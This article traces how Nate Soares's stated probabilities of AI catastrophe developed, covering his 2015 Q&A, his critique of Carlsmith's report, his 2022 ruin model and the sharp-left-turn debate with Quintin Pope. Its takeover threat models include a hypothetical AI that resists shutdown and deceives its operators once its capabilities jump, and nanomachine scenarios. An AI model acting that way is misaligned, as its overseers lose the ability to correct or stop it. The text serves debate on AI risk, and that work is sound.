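# Nate Soares's stated estimates of AI doom and how they evolved, 2014–2025

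## Soares's early view of the risk, 2014–2020

Nate Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and a prominent advocate of the view that advanced AI will probably destroy humanity. He joined MIRI in 2014 and became its executive director in June 2015. The institute began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, according to the notes for the London Futurists podcast episode *The AI disconnect*, which featured Soares as a guest. In *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017), the institute described its mission as making sure that smarter-than-human AI has a positive impact on the world.

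Soares has often said publicly how likely he thinks an AI catastrophe is. In the early years he described the risk in words. He first gave detailed percentages in 2021, and some of his later estimates exceed 90%. People who work on AI risk call such a figure a p(doom), meaning one person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do roughly all human intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every intellectual task. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend. Timelines are estimates of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive.

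Comparing two p(doom) figures is of little use unless the reader knows what each counts as doom, by what date, and on what condition. Doom can mean extinction, but some estimates measure something broader. *AN #80*, an issue of a newsletter about alignment research, gives the researcher Paul Christiano's estimate that AI risk lowers the expected value of the future by roughly 10%. A 10% chance of losing all of that value would produce this figure, but so would a 20% chance of losing half of it without human extinction.

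Dates matter because risk accumulates. A steady risk of 1% per decade comes to about 10% over a century and about 63% over a thousand years. Conditions can matter even more. Leaving aside disasters that involve no superintelligence, the overall probability is a product:

P(doom) = P(someone builds superintelligence) × P(doom, if someone builds it)

Two people who both see a 50% chance that anyone builds superintelligence in a given period agree exactly if one puts the chance of doom at 90% if it is built and the other puts the overall chance at 45%. Readers often mistake the first kind of estimate, which is conditional, for an overall forecast.

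### From politics to AI risk

Soares came to the subject through politics. He told the story in *On saving the world*, an autobiographical essay on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, which he wrote while he was still a software engineer at Google. At eight, after his first communion, he asked his priest how to do something for God, and the adults' fuss puzzled him. They professed to believe in an infinitely good creator but seemed content to sing hymns once a week. He says he first encountered what he calls "civilizational inadequacy" that day. At the end of ninth grade he learned how the United States government works, concluded that nobody was carefully managing the most important system of all, and began to see sickness and injustice as products of neglect.

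He spent most of the following decade trying to design a better social system. While writing a website meant to put readers in a more rational frame of mind, he kept coming across the Sequences, a long series of essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. He read there about the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI good at designing AI improves itself faster and faster.

Soares already accepted most of the argument's premises. He had long since decided that little could constrain a strong intelligence. He had vaguely assumed that an AI would seek out good values, but he was a moral relativist and gave up the idea easily. He also distrusted society. If governments could not handle ordinary coordination problems, he had little reason to expect them to handle this one.

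Soares knew that he leaned towards Yudkowsky's view of the problem because he had learned about it from Yudkowsky's writing, so he tried to reassess it without that bias. He was careful not to be swayed by a neat story or by arguments that rest on enormous stakes alone, and not to trust his own reasoning too much. The process took many months, and by July 2013 he agreed with MIRI's conclusions.

The essay gives no odds for those conclusions. It does mention a "one in a million" chance that a single person can save the world, but as part of an argument for having a million people try.

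The evidence for society's incompetence is also thin, and comes largely from one person's disappointments at school and in church. One commenter under the essay disputed the American example, pointing out that the framers of the Constitution had studied the loopholes in earlier systems, especially England's, and that the result had worked tolerably well for over two centuries. Another argued that society muddles along and has not yet destroyed itself, but conceded that recent decades had brought enough change to put that record in doubt. Soares's position depends on that concession, because a civilization can be good at fixing problems slowly and still fail at a danger that allows only one attempt.

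### The question session of June 2015

Soares gave his fullest early answers in *I am Nate Soares, AMA!*, a three-hour written Q&A on the Effective Altruism Forum on 11 June 2015, in his second week as executive director. He replied "Not great" when asked for the probability that mankind, or a "good" successor species, would survive the next 1,000 years (Soares, 2015).

That answer is gloomy, but the question was very wide. It covered nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI, spanned a millennium, and counted a future without humans as survival if the successors were good ones. The phrase is also hard to convert into a number. When the same person asked how likely MIRI was to be the first to create an AGI better than any human at programming, Soares again answered "Not great" and added that MIRI was not attempting to build an AGI. Elsewhere in the session, he called it unlikely that MIRI would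 finish the necessary theory early enough to consider designing AI systems itself. If he used "Not great" for an event that remote, the phrase doesn't show how poor he thought humanity's chances were.

Asked when AI would arrive, Soares gave a 90% confidence interval of "maybe 5 to 80 years", assuming no global catastrophe came first, and said this meant "I don't know." Counted from the session, the interval runs from 2020 to 2095. He did not say where the middle of his estimate lay, or how he divided the remaining 10% between earlier and later dates. The agenda he wrote for MIRI with his colleague Benja Fallenstein was vaguer. Its introduction, which appears in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, says that, barring catastrophe, AI will "one day" meet or exceed human-level general intelligence.

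Soares was more confident about what would happen next, and "fairly strongly" expected a fast takeoff, a jump over days to months from roughly human-level AI to something far more capable. He reasoned that a system better than humans at designing AI, with access to its own software and to new hardware, would improve itself rapidly unless something prevented it. He could name only a few things that might. Hardware could be the limiting factor, every operator of every such system could remove every incentive to self-improve, or the first powerful AI could be strong enough to prevent all intelligence explosions yet built not to undergo one itself. He thought the last was the most plausible, if the leading developers aimed for it, but still hard to achieve.

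Ryan Carey, one of the participants, suggested another possibility: extra intelligence might bring small returns near the human level and large ones only far above it, so that the first superhuman system would improve for a while and then level off. Soares replied with a thought experiment. Given a readable version of his own source code, money to speed up his thinking and the ability to make many copies of himself, he expected to become "superintelligent" fairly quickly. This relies heavily on the code being readable, an advantage that a large trained neural network, whose workings even its makers struggle to interpret, does not automatically have. Soares also mentioned a recent dinner at which a group of AI scientists, some of them very sceptical about long-term safety, had all said that they expected a fast takeoff. He admitted that he could not reconcile this with a survey by the philosopher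 Nick Bostrom in which only a minority held that view. Another participant wondered whether the guests had simply followed the first respected person to speak.

Soares expected a "singleton", a single dominant power, in the long run. A lasting balance of power would require many systems to stay at about the same level for a long time, which he called difficult but not impossible. Openly shared early designs and slow, inefficient algorithms would make it more likely. A single dominant AI with the wrong goals would have no rival to check it, so his expectation makes alignment considerably more important.

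Soares made his bleakest statement of the day when asked whether MIRI's work might do harm, for instance by publishing ideas that help others build unfriendly AI. "Unfriendly AI" was the older term for a powerful AI whose goals conflict with human welfare. Soares answered that the default path leads "almost entirely" to unfriendly AI. If so, research that speeds up AI in general mostly makes the losses happen sooner, while alignment research creates some wins that would not otherwise exist. He called that a fair trade. He said he would rather have AI in ten years, built on a decade of real understanding, than in twenty years, built on "19 years of hacks and 1 year of patches".

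That argument works only if the default path is nearly hopeless. Someone who gives that path a 50% chance of ending well has a lot to lose from haste, and would want the extra ten years. "Almost entirely" is therefore a strong claim, and it applies only if nobody changes the course of events. Soares was then running an organisation whose purpose was to change it.

He could see only two ways of doing so. One was to design an aligned AGI from scratch that was powerful enough to stop badly aligned systems from going through intelligence explosions of their own. The other was a very large amount of global coordination, which would let humanity either proceed slowly or go straight to whole brain emulation (running a copied human brain on a computer) before anyone built a cruder brain-inspired AI. He thought both paths looked "pretty hard to walk", though aligned AGI looked slightly more promising.

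The margin was small, and he did not dismiss coordination. When asked which task in reducing existential risk was most neglected, he named policy work and international coordination. He reasoned that building an aligned AI would be much harder during an arms race. He said this years before he began calling for a halt to AI development.

Soares's answer to Peter Hurford, who had written sceptically about charitable causes without proven results, suggests a reason for the ranking. Soares agreed that people are bad at producing large social changes on purpose, but thought they were surprisingly good at producing mathematics. He cited Church and Turing on computing, Shannon on information and Kolmogorov on probability as people who had laid the theoretical foundations of a field. MIRI hoped to do the same for advanced AI, where little of that theory existed. Soares said that even with unlimited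 computing power, he would not know how to write a program that reliably pursued a goal as simple as making as much diamond as possible.

Soares thus trusted small groups doing theory, alongside the distrust of institutions he expressed in *On saving the world*. His examples are all successes, but in the same session he observed that people had worked on decision theory for centuries without solving the parts that matter for alignment. He also allowed that it might be possible to build a safe AGI without understanding why it works, but did not think this likely enough "to bet the universe on it".

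Soares did not reply in the thread to two questions that might have drawn out a firmer estimate. The first was why Yudkowsky and others had said MIRI had a "medium" probability of success, and how they defined success. The second was whether the mood at MIRI had changed from desperation to optimism.

### Advice for bad odds

Outside his work for MIRI, Soares wrote a blog called *Minding Our Way*, much of it about how to keep working on problems far larger than oneself. In a series that began with *Replacing guilt* (So8res, 2015; So8res is his username), he observes that guilt or shame drives many people and looks for a better motivation. In later posts, he describes the world as dark and humanity's future as precarious. He advises readers to face the worst outcome in detail, including the end of the world, and to accept that it could happen. He also advises against letting one's mood follow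 the state of the world, because grimness helps with a hard task at hand but is of little use as a gauge of global affairs.

Soares's forecast can't be inferred from such passages, because a person can follow this advice whether they put the risk of catastrophe at 5% or 95%. The same goes for his writing on the blog about caring, where he argues that feelings do not grow in step with the number of people affected and that one should multiply instead. That argument concerns how much would be lost, so readers could accept all of it and still disagree completely with Soares about p(doom), which is how likely the loss is.

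### What MIRI published under Soares

Attributing MIRI's publications from these years to Soares requires some care. MIRI (2016) named Soares as one of five people who would answer questions at another session in October 2016, so a remark there about humanity's chances counts as his only if it appears under his name. A byline on the MIRI blog did not mean sole authorship either. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) noted that he had not written all of the words and that the ideas had grown out of work with other staff, and added that bylines on the blog had meant roughly this for some time.

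The update explained a new research programme that had begun with ideas from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) lists the update's main themes as "deconfusion" (trying to become less confused about the basic questions of alignment), a decision to keep new results private by default, and an appeal for recruits. The privacy decision makes Soares's later estimates harder to judge, because from then on outsiders could see less of the research that informed his view of how alignment was going.

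Soares made yearly predictions about how much progress MIRI would make in each of its research areas, until his colleague Scott Garrabrant took over the job in MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018). The only percentage Soares is known to have given for the future of AI as a whole in these years is the 90% in his 2015 interval for when AI might arrive. No percentage of his for the chance that AI destroys humanity is known from before 2021.

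## How the 2021 and 2022 estimates were built

In April 2021 Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), he split the argument for catastrophe into premises, gave each a probability and multiplied them. Soares, who had already criticised a draft, responded to the finished report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Soares, 2021). He praised the reasoning and agreed that the risk was at least 5%, but his own estimate was 77%.

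### Two sets of numbers for three premises

Carlsmith was concerned with AI systems that would outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or political strategy. These systems would also make plans in pursuit of objectives and understand what they would gain from power over people. His main argument has six premises, but Soares worked mainly from an appendix that compresses them into three. The probability assigned to each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true.

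The first premise is that such systems become possible and affordable by 2070. The second is that building systems that would not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building systems that would do so but still look attractive enough to deploy. The third is that the misaligned systems, once deployed, disempower humanity to a degree that amounts to an existential catastrophe. This need not mean extinction, since people could survive with no control over their future.

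| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Soares | Carlsmith's total if only this number changes to Soares's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI is feasible | 65% | 85% | 6% |
| Aligning it is much harder than not | 35% | 95% | 12% |
| Misaligned systems disempower humanity | 20% | 95% | 22% |
| All three | about 5% | about 77% | |

Soares's total is 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 77%. If the first premise is true, his estimate of the risk rises to 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. Carlsmith's estimate on the same assumption is 7%. The two therefore disagreed far more about what would happen after dangerous AI arrived than about when it would arrive.

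Soares's numbers leave 23 points for survival. Fifteen of them come from worlds where nobody can build such systems by 2070, and the other two premises supply about four each. The fifteen are a reprieve, because people in those worlds may still face the same problem later. Carlsmith asked how the numbers would change if AGI came after 2070, and Soares replied that he would give humanity much better odds. (That reply, like several others in the exchange, appears as a summary by Rob Bensinger, his colleague at MIRI.)

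The comparison is inexact because Soares substituted his own idea of a dangerous AI, capable of "long and deep cognitive chains" that lead to things like lethal nanomachines. He acknowledged that this might explain some of the disagreement. A more frightening system makes the third premise easier to believe, but it should also be harder to build by 2070. Carlsmith noticed this and said he was open to betting against 85% if Soares meant something that demanding.

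### The multi-stage fallacy

Soares thought that even 77% was a bit too low. He put some extra probability on catastrophes outside Carlsmith's conditions, mostly cases where somebody unintentionally deploys a dangerous system that doesn't look attractive to deploy. He also suspected that the method had lowered his own numbers.

Soares called the error the multi-stage fallacy, in which someone splits an event into many steps and underestimates the probability of each step given that the earlier ones happened. Someone who wants to look reasonably uncertain will put each step near 50%, and *n* such steps multiply to 1 in 2ⁿ. Six steps give about 1.6% and three give 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of those two figures, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the multi-step format.

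His remedy was to let the later probabilities become extreme. If the first few steps of a forecast come true, the reasoning behind it was probably at least partly right, and the remaining steps deserve much more confidence than they would on their own. He tested himself by quickly assigning Carlsmith's six premises probabilities of 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which gave 69%. The long and short versions make much the same argument, so the extra steps had lowered his estimate by eight points.

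Carlsmith's own numbers don't show this pattern. His probabilities multiply to 5.1% in the six-premise version and 4.6% in the three-premise version, whereas a forecaster who gave every premise 50% would get an estimate eight times higher from the shorter version. The agreement is weak evidence, though, because Carlsmith had tried to keep the versions consistent and said he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

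In his replies to Soares, he argued that some claims do have several parts. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and, shortly afterwards, get hit by lightning while a shark is eating you, it is right to multiply the probabilities of the parts. The AI argument seemed to him to have at least two parts, since AI has to arrive and everyone has to die as a result. He had also warned, in the comments on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, that not breaking a claim into parts can hide how much it requires.

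Carlsmith had also restated his argument positively, as a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares did not accept this as a correction, because in that version humanity is safe if any one premise fails. A disjunctive argument, which offers many separate routes to an outcome, inflates the estimate of its probability, while a conjunctive argument, which requires every step, deflates it. Soares wanted to see a conjunctive argument for survival. As an example, he supposed that humanity must have at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. If the probabilities of these are 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. He stressed that these were not his numbers. Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that survival needs all three, since a mediocre research community might still solve an easy problem. Each such exception raises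 the chance of survival above 22.5%.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, partly agreed with Soares about the framing. Lifland thought that asking how catastrophe might happen led readers to underrate the number of developers who could cause it. He preferred to ask how humanity could reach a state in which nobody deploys such a system. Carlsmith accepted that this state mattered but thought a wider focus on good outcomes would bring in too many other issues, including misuse and disasters unrelated to AI. Lifland's own numbers for the six premises multiply to about 30%, which is six times Carlsmith's total but less than half of Soares's 77%. A six-step argument can evidently produce a high estimate.

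### Timelines and gradual progress

Soares based his 85% partly on AI's past progress. He thought AI had plausibly come further since 1970 than it still had to go. Fifteen years earlier, sceptics could point to things AI could not do, such as basic image recognition or playing Go well. AI could now do most of those things, and in his experience people had become nervous about naming new ones it could not do. He said he would have no right to complain if AGI came in two years, or ten, or twenty, but he did not say it was imminent. In 2015 he had given an interval of 5 to 80 years without indicating where within it he expected AGI. The new figure put most of the probability before 2070.

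Carlsmith replied that AI might turn out like brain emulation, where more than 50 years of impressive neuroscience could still have left researchers less than halfway to the goal. He added that people might fail to name the remaining hurdles because they understood the problem too poorly to see them. He would not have been very shocked by AGI in five years, but he thought two was "pushing it". This disagreement over timelines explains little of the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77%, since Carlsmith would have estimated only 6% if he had adopted Soares's timelines and kept his other views.

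They differed more about how suddenly AI would become dangerous. Soares thought in terms of a "decisive strategic advantage", enough power to overcome everyone else. His standard example was a swarm of nanomachines that spreads silently into every human bloodstream and then kills everyone at once. He believed that the main obstacle to designing such a swarm was the quality of thinking required, and that results would come in jumps, because an AI that got 90% of the way through the reasoning would not get a nanomachine with 90% of the effect.

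Carlsmith replied that there is a sharp line between flying and not flying, yet the first powered aircraft travelled only hundreds of feet, and later ones improved on that. Soares conceded that a nearly finished design would be useful for many things, but said it would not "90%-save the world". His reply addresses what humanity needs for a rescue. Carlsmith's analogy also raises the separate possibility that people will first meet weak and survivable versions of the danger.

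Carlsmith expected researchers to spend years working with systems advanced enough for them to learn about the real problem, and he expected limited deployments that developers could withdraw. Soares expected the crucial work to fall between when the first team has a sufficiently capable AGI and when somebody deploys one. His argument therefore required only that alignment be too hard to finish in that window, not that it be the hardest technical problem in history. He thought AI tools might determine whether the final phase lasts three months or three years, but that this mattered much less than how well prepared people were when it began.

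### Human competence

Soares had little faith in the people who would be in charge. He said the future would look more like *Catch-22*, a war novel full of blunderers, than the film *Saving Private Ryan*, with its dutiful soldiers. In one of his scenarios, developers catch an AI drawing up plans to kill everyone, retrain it until such plans stop appearing, and carry on. Carlsmith thought that the head of an AI company who saw such plans would react far more strongly, though he was less sure about subtler signs. He added that some incompetence helps, because people distrust strange technology and may overreact to small accidents, as they have with nuclear power.

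Much of the disagreement about the third premise concerned warning shots, visible and survivable AI incidents that might lead people to act against a larger danger. Soares expected few of them, because an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would probably be close to being able to kill everyone. He also expected society to waste any that occurred. He argued that COVID-19 had been a 10-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and he was willing to bet that it would not end gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, worldwide. He said that only a handful of academics defended that research, whereas enormous business interests supported AI.

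Carlsmith called the example "fairly compelling" but pointed to the reaction to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were much smaller disasters. He imagined a rogue AI that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people before humanity stops it by switching off the internet. He could readily picture such an event leading to research bans and even threats to bomb large computing centres. Soares agreed that it might be enough but did not expect it to happen, because the AI would have to be strong enough to kill 50 million people but too weak to kill everyone else.

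That concession qualifies the claim about wasted warnings and makes Soares's 95% for the third premise depend heavily on how quickly he expects AI to become dangerous. If the danger grows gradually enough for a disaster of that size to come first, he has much less reason to be so confident.

Carlsmith was considering a higher probability that trillion-dollar damage would grow into full disempowerment. In May 2022 he added a note to his report raising his overall estimate to above 10%. He did not revise the individual premises in the note or credit any critic. He had warned from the start that the total was unstable, because it ranged from about 1% to 40% depending on whether he used low or high values for the premises.

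### The July 2022 model

Soares gave a higher figure on 27 July 2022, in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (So8res, 2022), putting ruin at ">90% likely in our lifetimes". People kept telling him he seemed to regard catastrophe as a narrow target that humanity would somehow hit. Others thought he was arguing from a small chance of enormous harm. He rejected both readings and said survival was the narrow target.

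The figure covers only misalignment, not deliberate misuse of AI, which Soares considered a more moderate risk if humanity cleared all the other hurdles. He allowed for the chance that humanity avoids the alignment problem altogether, for instance by achieving whole brain emulation first, and still put his unconditional estimate above 90%.

He listed three groups of things that must go right, the first of which concerns the state of the world. There has to be some way to use an early AGI to stop others from destroying the world, and a leading developer has to know of it and accept it. The developer also needs time, so it must be years ahead of everyone else or have cautious, friendly rivals. Governments must not prevent the plan from working by intervening clumsily.

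The second group is technical. Alignment researchers need real influence over how developers build and deploy AGI, and they need to spot every lethal problem early enough to solve it. They must do much of this work before they have an AGI to study, unless the world can hold off deploying a misaligned one until they finish.

The remaining conditions apply inside the organisation that gets there first. Its managers have to tell real alignment solutions from fake ones under intense time pressure, and its staff have to notice warning signs and be influential enough for others to listen. The team must not split up or leak its technology.

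Soares called this a toy model and gave no probability for any item, so readers cannot derive the 90% by multiplying. He also anticipated the objection that this was the multi-stage fallacy in reverse, and admitted that the items are correlated. A civilisation competent enough to solve one is more likely to solve the others.

As an illustration, if each of the three groups has a 20% chance of going right and they are independent, humanity survives 0.8% of the time. If general competence settles all three together, humanity survives 20% of the time, and the chance of ruin falls to 80%. A long list of requirements therefore can't support an estimate of ruin above 90% unless humanity very probably lacks that competence. Soares accepted this, writing that no number of extra problems could push the chance of survival below the chance that he was wrong about humanity's future competence.

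He again cited the pandemic as evidence. By his account, the US government banned private testing, confiscated protective equipment that states had bought and told citizens not to use any. He also thought that most alignment research ignored the problems likely to be lethal. He still had some hope because he might be wrong about competence, his whole model might be badly off, and there was a "teeny chance" that humanity would meet every requirement anyway. He had told Carlsmith that most of his hope came from surprises he had not yet thought of.

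Another 2022 essay, which Bensinger helped expand, shows the importance of competence even more clearly. It explains why the best futures need superintelligent AI. Soares guessed that a third of technologically advanced alien species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. The rest avoid it, perhaps because they are smarter or better coordinated than humans, and he described alignment as "hard but not that hard". He also gave 4 to 1 odds that a humanity which never built superintelligence would eventually fall to aliens or their AI. He called the essay's numbers rough and unstable, and neither of these measures the chance that humans destroy themselves with AI. But they suggest that his estimate for humanity reflects a low opinion of human competence more than a belief that no species could solve alignment.

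### Replies to the 2022 model

A commenter called titotal objected that Soares had treated the victory of an early rogue AI as nearly certain without stating it as a premise, and added that an AI could be misaligned without causing extinction. Bensinger replied that human intelligence is a low bar, since evolution never selected people for scientific ability. He also pointed to the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed 2,500 years of human play after about 72 hours of playing itself. He granted that this proved nothing about science in the physical world. Go has complete rules and allows endless practice, while some of the technology an AI might need for a takeover could, as Carlsmith noted, require laboratories, workers and experiments. A year earlier, Soares had put roughly the premise titotal identified at 95%, as the probability that misaligned systems would disempower humanity. Leaving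 it out in 2022 obscured one of the most important inputs to his estimate.

Another commenter, RAB, complained that Soares had left out other ways things could go well, such as a very slow takeoff, a later arrival of AGI or a huge effort after a warning shot. Bensinger answered that the post was mainly for people who knew MIRI was pessimistic but could not see why Soares thought so many routes led to ruin. The post's intended audience explains why Soares left these possibilities out, but it is not evidence that a slow takeoff is unlikely.

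In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere (2023) was uneasy about estimates such as 80% doom by 2070, partly because he suspected that people find and spread arguments for doom more readily than arguments against it. In the discussion that followed, he said that Soares's July post stated Soares's beliefs but gave few mechanisms or counterarguments, so readers could judge each item only by how plausible it sounded. He also thought that the Department of Defense would probably handle an AGI threat, since he considered it more competent than the agencies behind the COVID response.

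Sempere leaned towards seeing AI risk as conjunctive, but felt social pressure to treat Soares's critique of Carlsmith as settled. Bensinger suggested that people around Sempere might be confusing four different claims, including that they personally found Soares persuasive and that Soares had debunked the idea that AI risk is conjunctive. He also asked Sempere for an example of a bad argument, and whether Sempere was accusing him or Soares of assigning "maximal probability" to doom. Sempere's complaint about mechanisms is fair to the July post on its own, but Soares had set out more mechanisms in his exchange with Carlsmith.

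### From 77% to above 90%

The two figures have different horizons. The first stops at 2070, while "our lifetimes", which Soares did not define, extends beyond that for many younger people. The effect of the longer horizon depends on the 15% of cases in which AGI has not arrived by 2070. If *x* is the chance of ruin in those cases, the total is

0.767 + 0.15*x*

and it passes 90% only if *x* is above about 89%. Soares had said that he would give much better odds in exactly those cases, so the longer horizon cannot explain the rise on its own.

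His belief that 77% was too low closes part of the gap. If he put the risk at 95% once AGI arrives by 2070, instead of the 90% implied by his quick numbers, then *x* only has to be about 62%. Shorter timelines would also close the gap, since a 95% chance of AGI by 2070 and a 95% risk if it arrives by then give a total of 90% before counting any risk after 2070.

The higher figure could therefore come from a somewhat gloomier view, shorter timelines, or more careful thought about the same view. Soares did not publish new numbers for the premises in July 2022, so readers cannot tell which. The change was modest at most, since in 2021 he had already put the risk at about 90% if dangerous AI became feasible by 2070.

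## Why Soares expects alignment to fail

Soares gave 95% to Carlsmith's premise about alignment. His argument in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* was that people would run out of time between the first capable AGI and the first disastrous deployment, not that the problem is close to impossible. He thought that only a huge coordination effort could lengthen that period much, and that civilisation was incapable of one. He compared hoping that alignment would turn out easy enough to do at the last minute to a programmer hoping that new code will have no bugs.

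Carlsmith gave some probability to the simpler view that AI systems "just do what you train them to do" and won't kill people unless somebody trains them to. If so, the length of the window hardly matters, because developers can do most of the work on weaker systems before it opens. Soares therefore has to explain why training that works on weaker systems would fail on stronger ones.

### The sharp left turn

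In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares argues that an AI's capabilities will carry over to new situations better than its alignment will. He uses "sharp left turn" for the point at which the capabilities carry over and the alignment doesn't. He expects that some team will eventually build an AI that generalises far enough beyond its training to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, and so to threaten the whole world largely on its own. He argues that the AI wouldn't need direct training in those skills, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering. It wouldn't need to redesign itself either, since humans can't redesign their own brains and are still far more capable than other animals.

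Soares expects capabilities to carry over because good thinking has a common structure. An AI that practises many different tasks keeps learning the same lessons about forming accurate beliefs and making useful plans, much as counting apples and counting coins teach the same arithmetic. He calls this an "attractor well", a state that training tends to reach from many starting points. Reaching it doesn't determine what the AI will use its abilities for. An AI that wants to make diamonds and one that wants to cure diseases both need to understand chemistry, so skill at chemistry doesn't reveal which one the developers have built. Soares sees no comparably strong pull that would align an AI's goals with those of its makers.

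He also expects an AI's existing good behaviour to weaken as the AI becomes more capable. A weak AI may accept being switched off simply because training gave it that habit. But almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that keeps running, and a stronger AI can work this out. The habit then conflicts with everything else it is trying to do. Soares expects the AI to drop the habit, as someone who learns arithmetic corrects a mistaken sum.

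Soares gives the example of an imaginary company called OpenMind. Its staff train an AI in games and simulations to pursue objectives that they describe in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and to avoid strip-mining the landscape in *Minecraft*. It also learns to answer moral questions correctly. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then the AI's capabilities increase sharply, and it begins to resist shutdown and to deceive its operators when deception is useful. OpenMind's earlier tests may have been competent, but the company ran them before the AI could do the reasoning that later changed its behaviour, so an AI could have passed them whether its goals were right or wrong.

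This makes the theory hard to test. Soares said in advance that good answers to moral questions from language models would be little evidence either way, and he admitted that sceptics were likely to remain sceptical until it was too late. He said he might change his mind if a technical understanding of intelligence undermined his model, or if he saw AI pass certain thresholds of capability without a turn. He could not define those thresholds and only hoped to recognise them when he saw them, so his supporters can always say that a capable and well-behaved model has not yet reached the turn.

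His forecast of disaster also depends on speed. The AI Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* entry defines the turn only as capabilities generalising across many domains while alignment does not. That could happen over several years, one domain at a time, in which case developers might see alignment fail in a domain where the failure was survivable and learn to repair it. The turn would be fatal only if people also missed it or lacked the time to respond.

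### What human evolution is meant to show

Soares's main evidence comes from human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who were good at passing on their genes, both directly and through relatives, which biologists call inclusive genetic fitness. It gave them hunger and sexual desire, which promoted genetic fitness long before any creature could understand the concept. Humans eventually came to understand it but did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing. Soares adds that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate but do not want to give up enjoying food and eat only as much as reproduction requires.

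He uses the same history as evidence that abilities can jump. With their machines, humans abruptly surpassed every other animal in airspeed, altitude and the weight of cargo they could carry. In the essay, Soares lists the usual replies but does not answer them. These are that natural selection is unintelligent, that humans may not have been so far above the trend, and that culture may have been an unrepeatable invention. He writes that he is "flatly summarizing" his point instead of arguing for it.

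One commenter on the essay rejected the condom example, arguing that humans are among the most successful species ever by any measure of genetic fitness, and that nobles through much of history deliberately planned to extend their bloodlines. The first point is true but doesn't answer Soares, whose claim is about what people pursue when pleasure and reproduction conflict. The nobles are a better counterexample because they show that some people pursue something close to fitness once they can reason about it.

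The alignment researcher Quintin Pope worked out the reply about culture in detail in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). On Pope's account, what an animal learns is lost when it dies, so only genes carry information forward. Humans can also teach the next generation. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time natural selection makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of this learning survives, culture moves about 100,000 times faster than genetic change.

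Pope concludes that humans leapt ahead because culture removed an enormous waste. AI developers have no waste of that size to remove. They put most of their computing power into one large model instead of training millions of small learners and deleting each one. They do train each new model from scratch, but each uses so much more computing power than the last that reusing the earlier work would help far less than culture helped humans.

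His separate answer to the condom example is that people learn their values during their own lives, whereas Soares treats modern humans as a system that natural selection trained in one environment and that now operates in another. A hunter-gatherer and a city-dweller are therefore more like two separate training runs in different environments, and a difference between them doesn't show how a single trained AI will behave when its environment changes.

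These arguments weaken Soares's evidence both for a sudden jump and for goals that fail to carry over. They don't refute the attractor well, his claim that many tasks teach the same thinking skills, because that claim doesn't depend on how humans evolved, but they do remove its only real example. Pope asks why, without the evidence from evolution, anyone should give much weight to a prediction as specific as a sudden jump in general ability just as every alignment technique fails.

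Pope's account of human history also has problems. Many animals learn skills from their parents without building civilisations, so the ability to pass on knowledge can't fully explain the human leap. A commenter called yefreitor pointed out that humans made a second leap, with farming and complex societies, long after they had culture, and suspected that more general facts about human intelligence were the explanation. This is a fair criticism of Pope, but it helps Soares only a little, because if nobody knows what caused the human leap, nobody can be confident that AI development shares the cause.

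Pope thought a fast takeoff could happen if AI systems began to do much of the research on AI, or if they sought out new training data. He expected either process to be less abrupt than the human leap and easier to study in advance with existing systems. He considered the second riskier because it might gradually draw an AI away from human values.

He also expected alignment to survive such advances. He listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent improvements in capability, and did not expect any of the techniques to conflict catastrophically with any of the improvements. This was mostly a judgement, and he urged researchers to test it by experiment. Most of the improvements made training cheaper, faster or more stable. None took a model past the threshold that Soares fears, so even if all 88 combinations worked, they would not show what happens beyond it.

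### Where the new abilities come from

In a second essay from July 2022, *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares discussed another objection, which he attributed to the researcher Vivek Hebbar. According to this objection, each step of training teaches an AI a little about how to achieve things and a little about which things to achieve, so if developers could score its actions correctly, enough training should make it both capable and aligned. Soares replied that this assumes all of the AI's abilities come from training. He expected many of them to come from elsewhere, just as much of what modern humans can do comes from their culture and textbooks rather than their genes.

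Soares and Pope therefore agree that culture gave humans much of their power, but disagree about whether AI will have an equivalent. Soares's picture would fit fairly well if an AI learned mainly by running its own experiments and building on its own notes, while Pope's would fit better if it learned only from data and feedback that its developers control. Steven Byrnes, who reviews the debate in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, similarly attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy or supervision AI systems will have, and ends up mostly pessimistic.

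### Soares's complaint about alignment research

In the same July essay, Soares considers whether each of the field's main research plans would still work after a sharp left turn. He does this mostly through imaginary conversations, and warns that he is probably misrepresenting some of the researchers.

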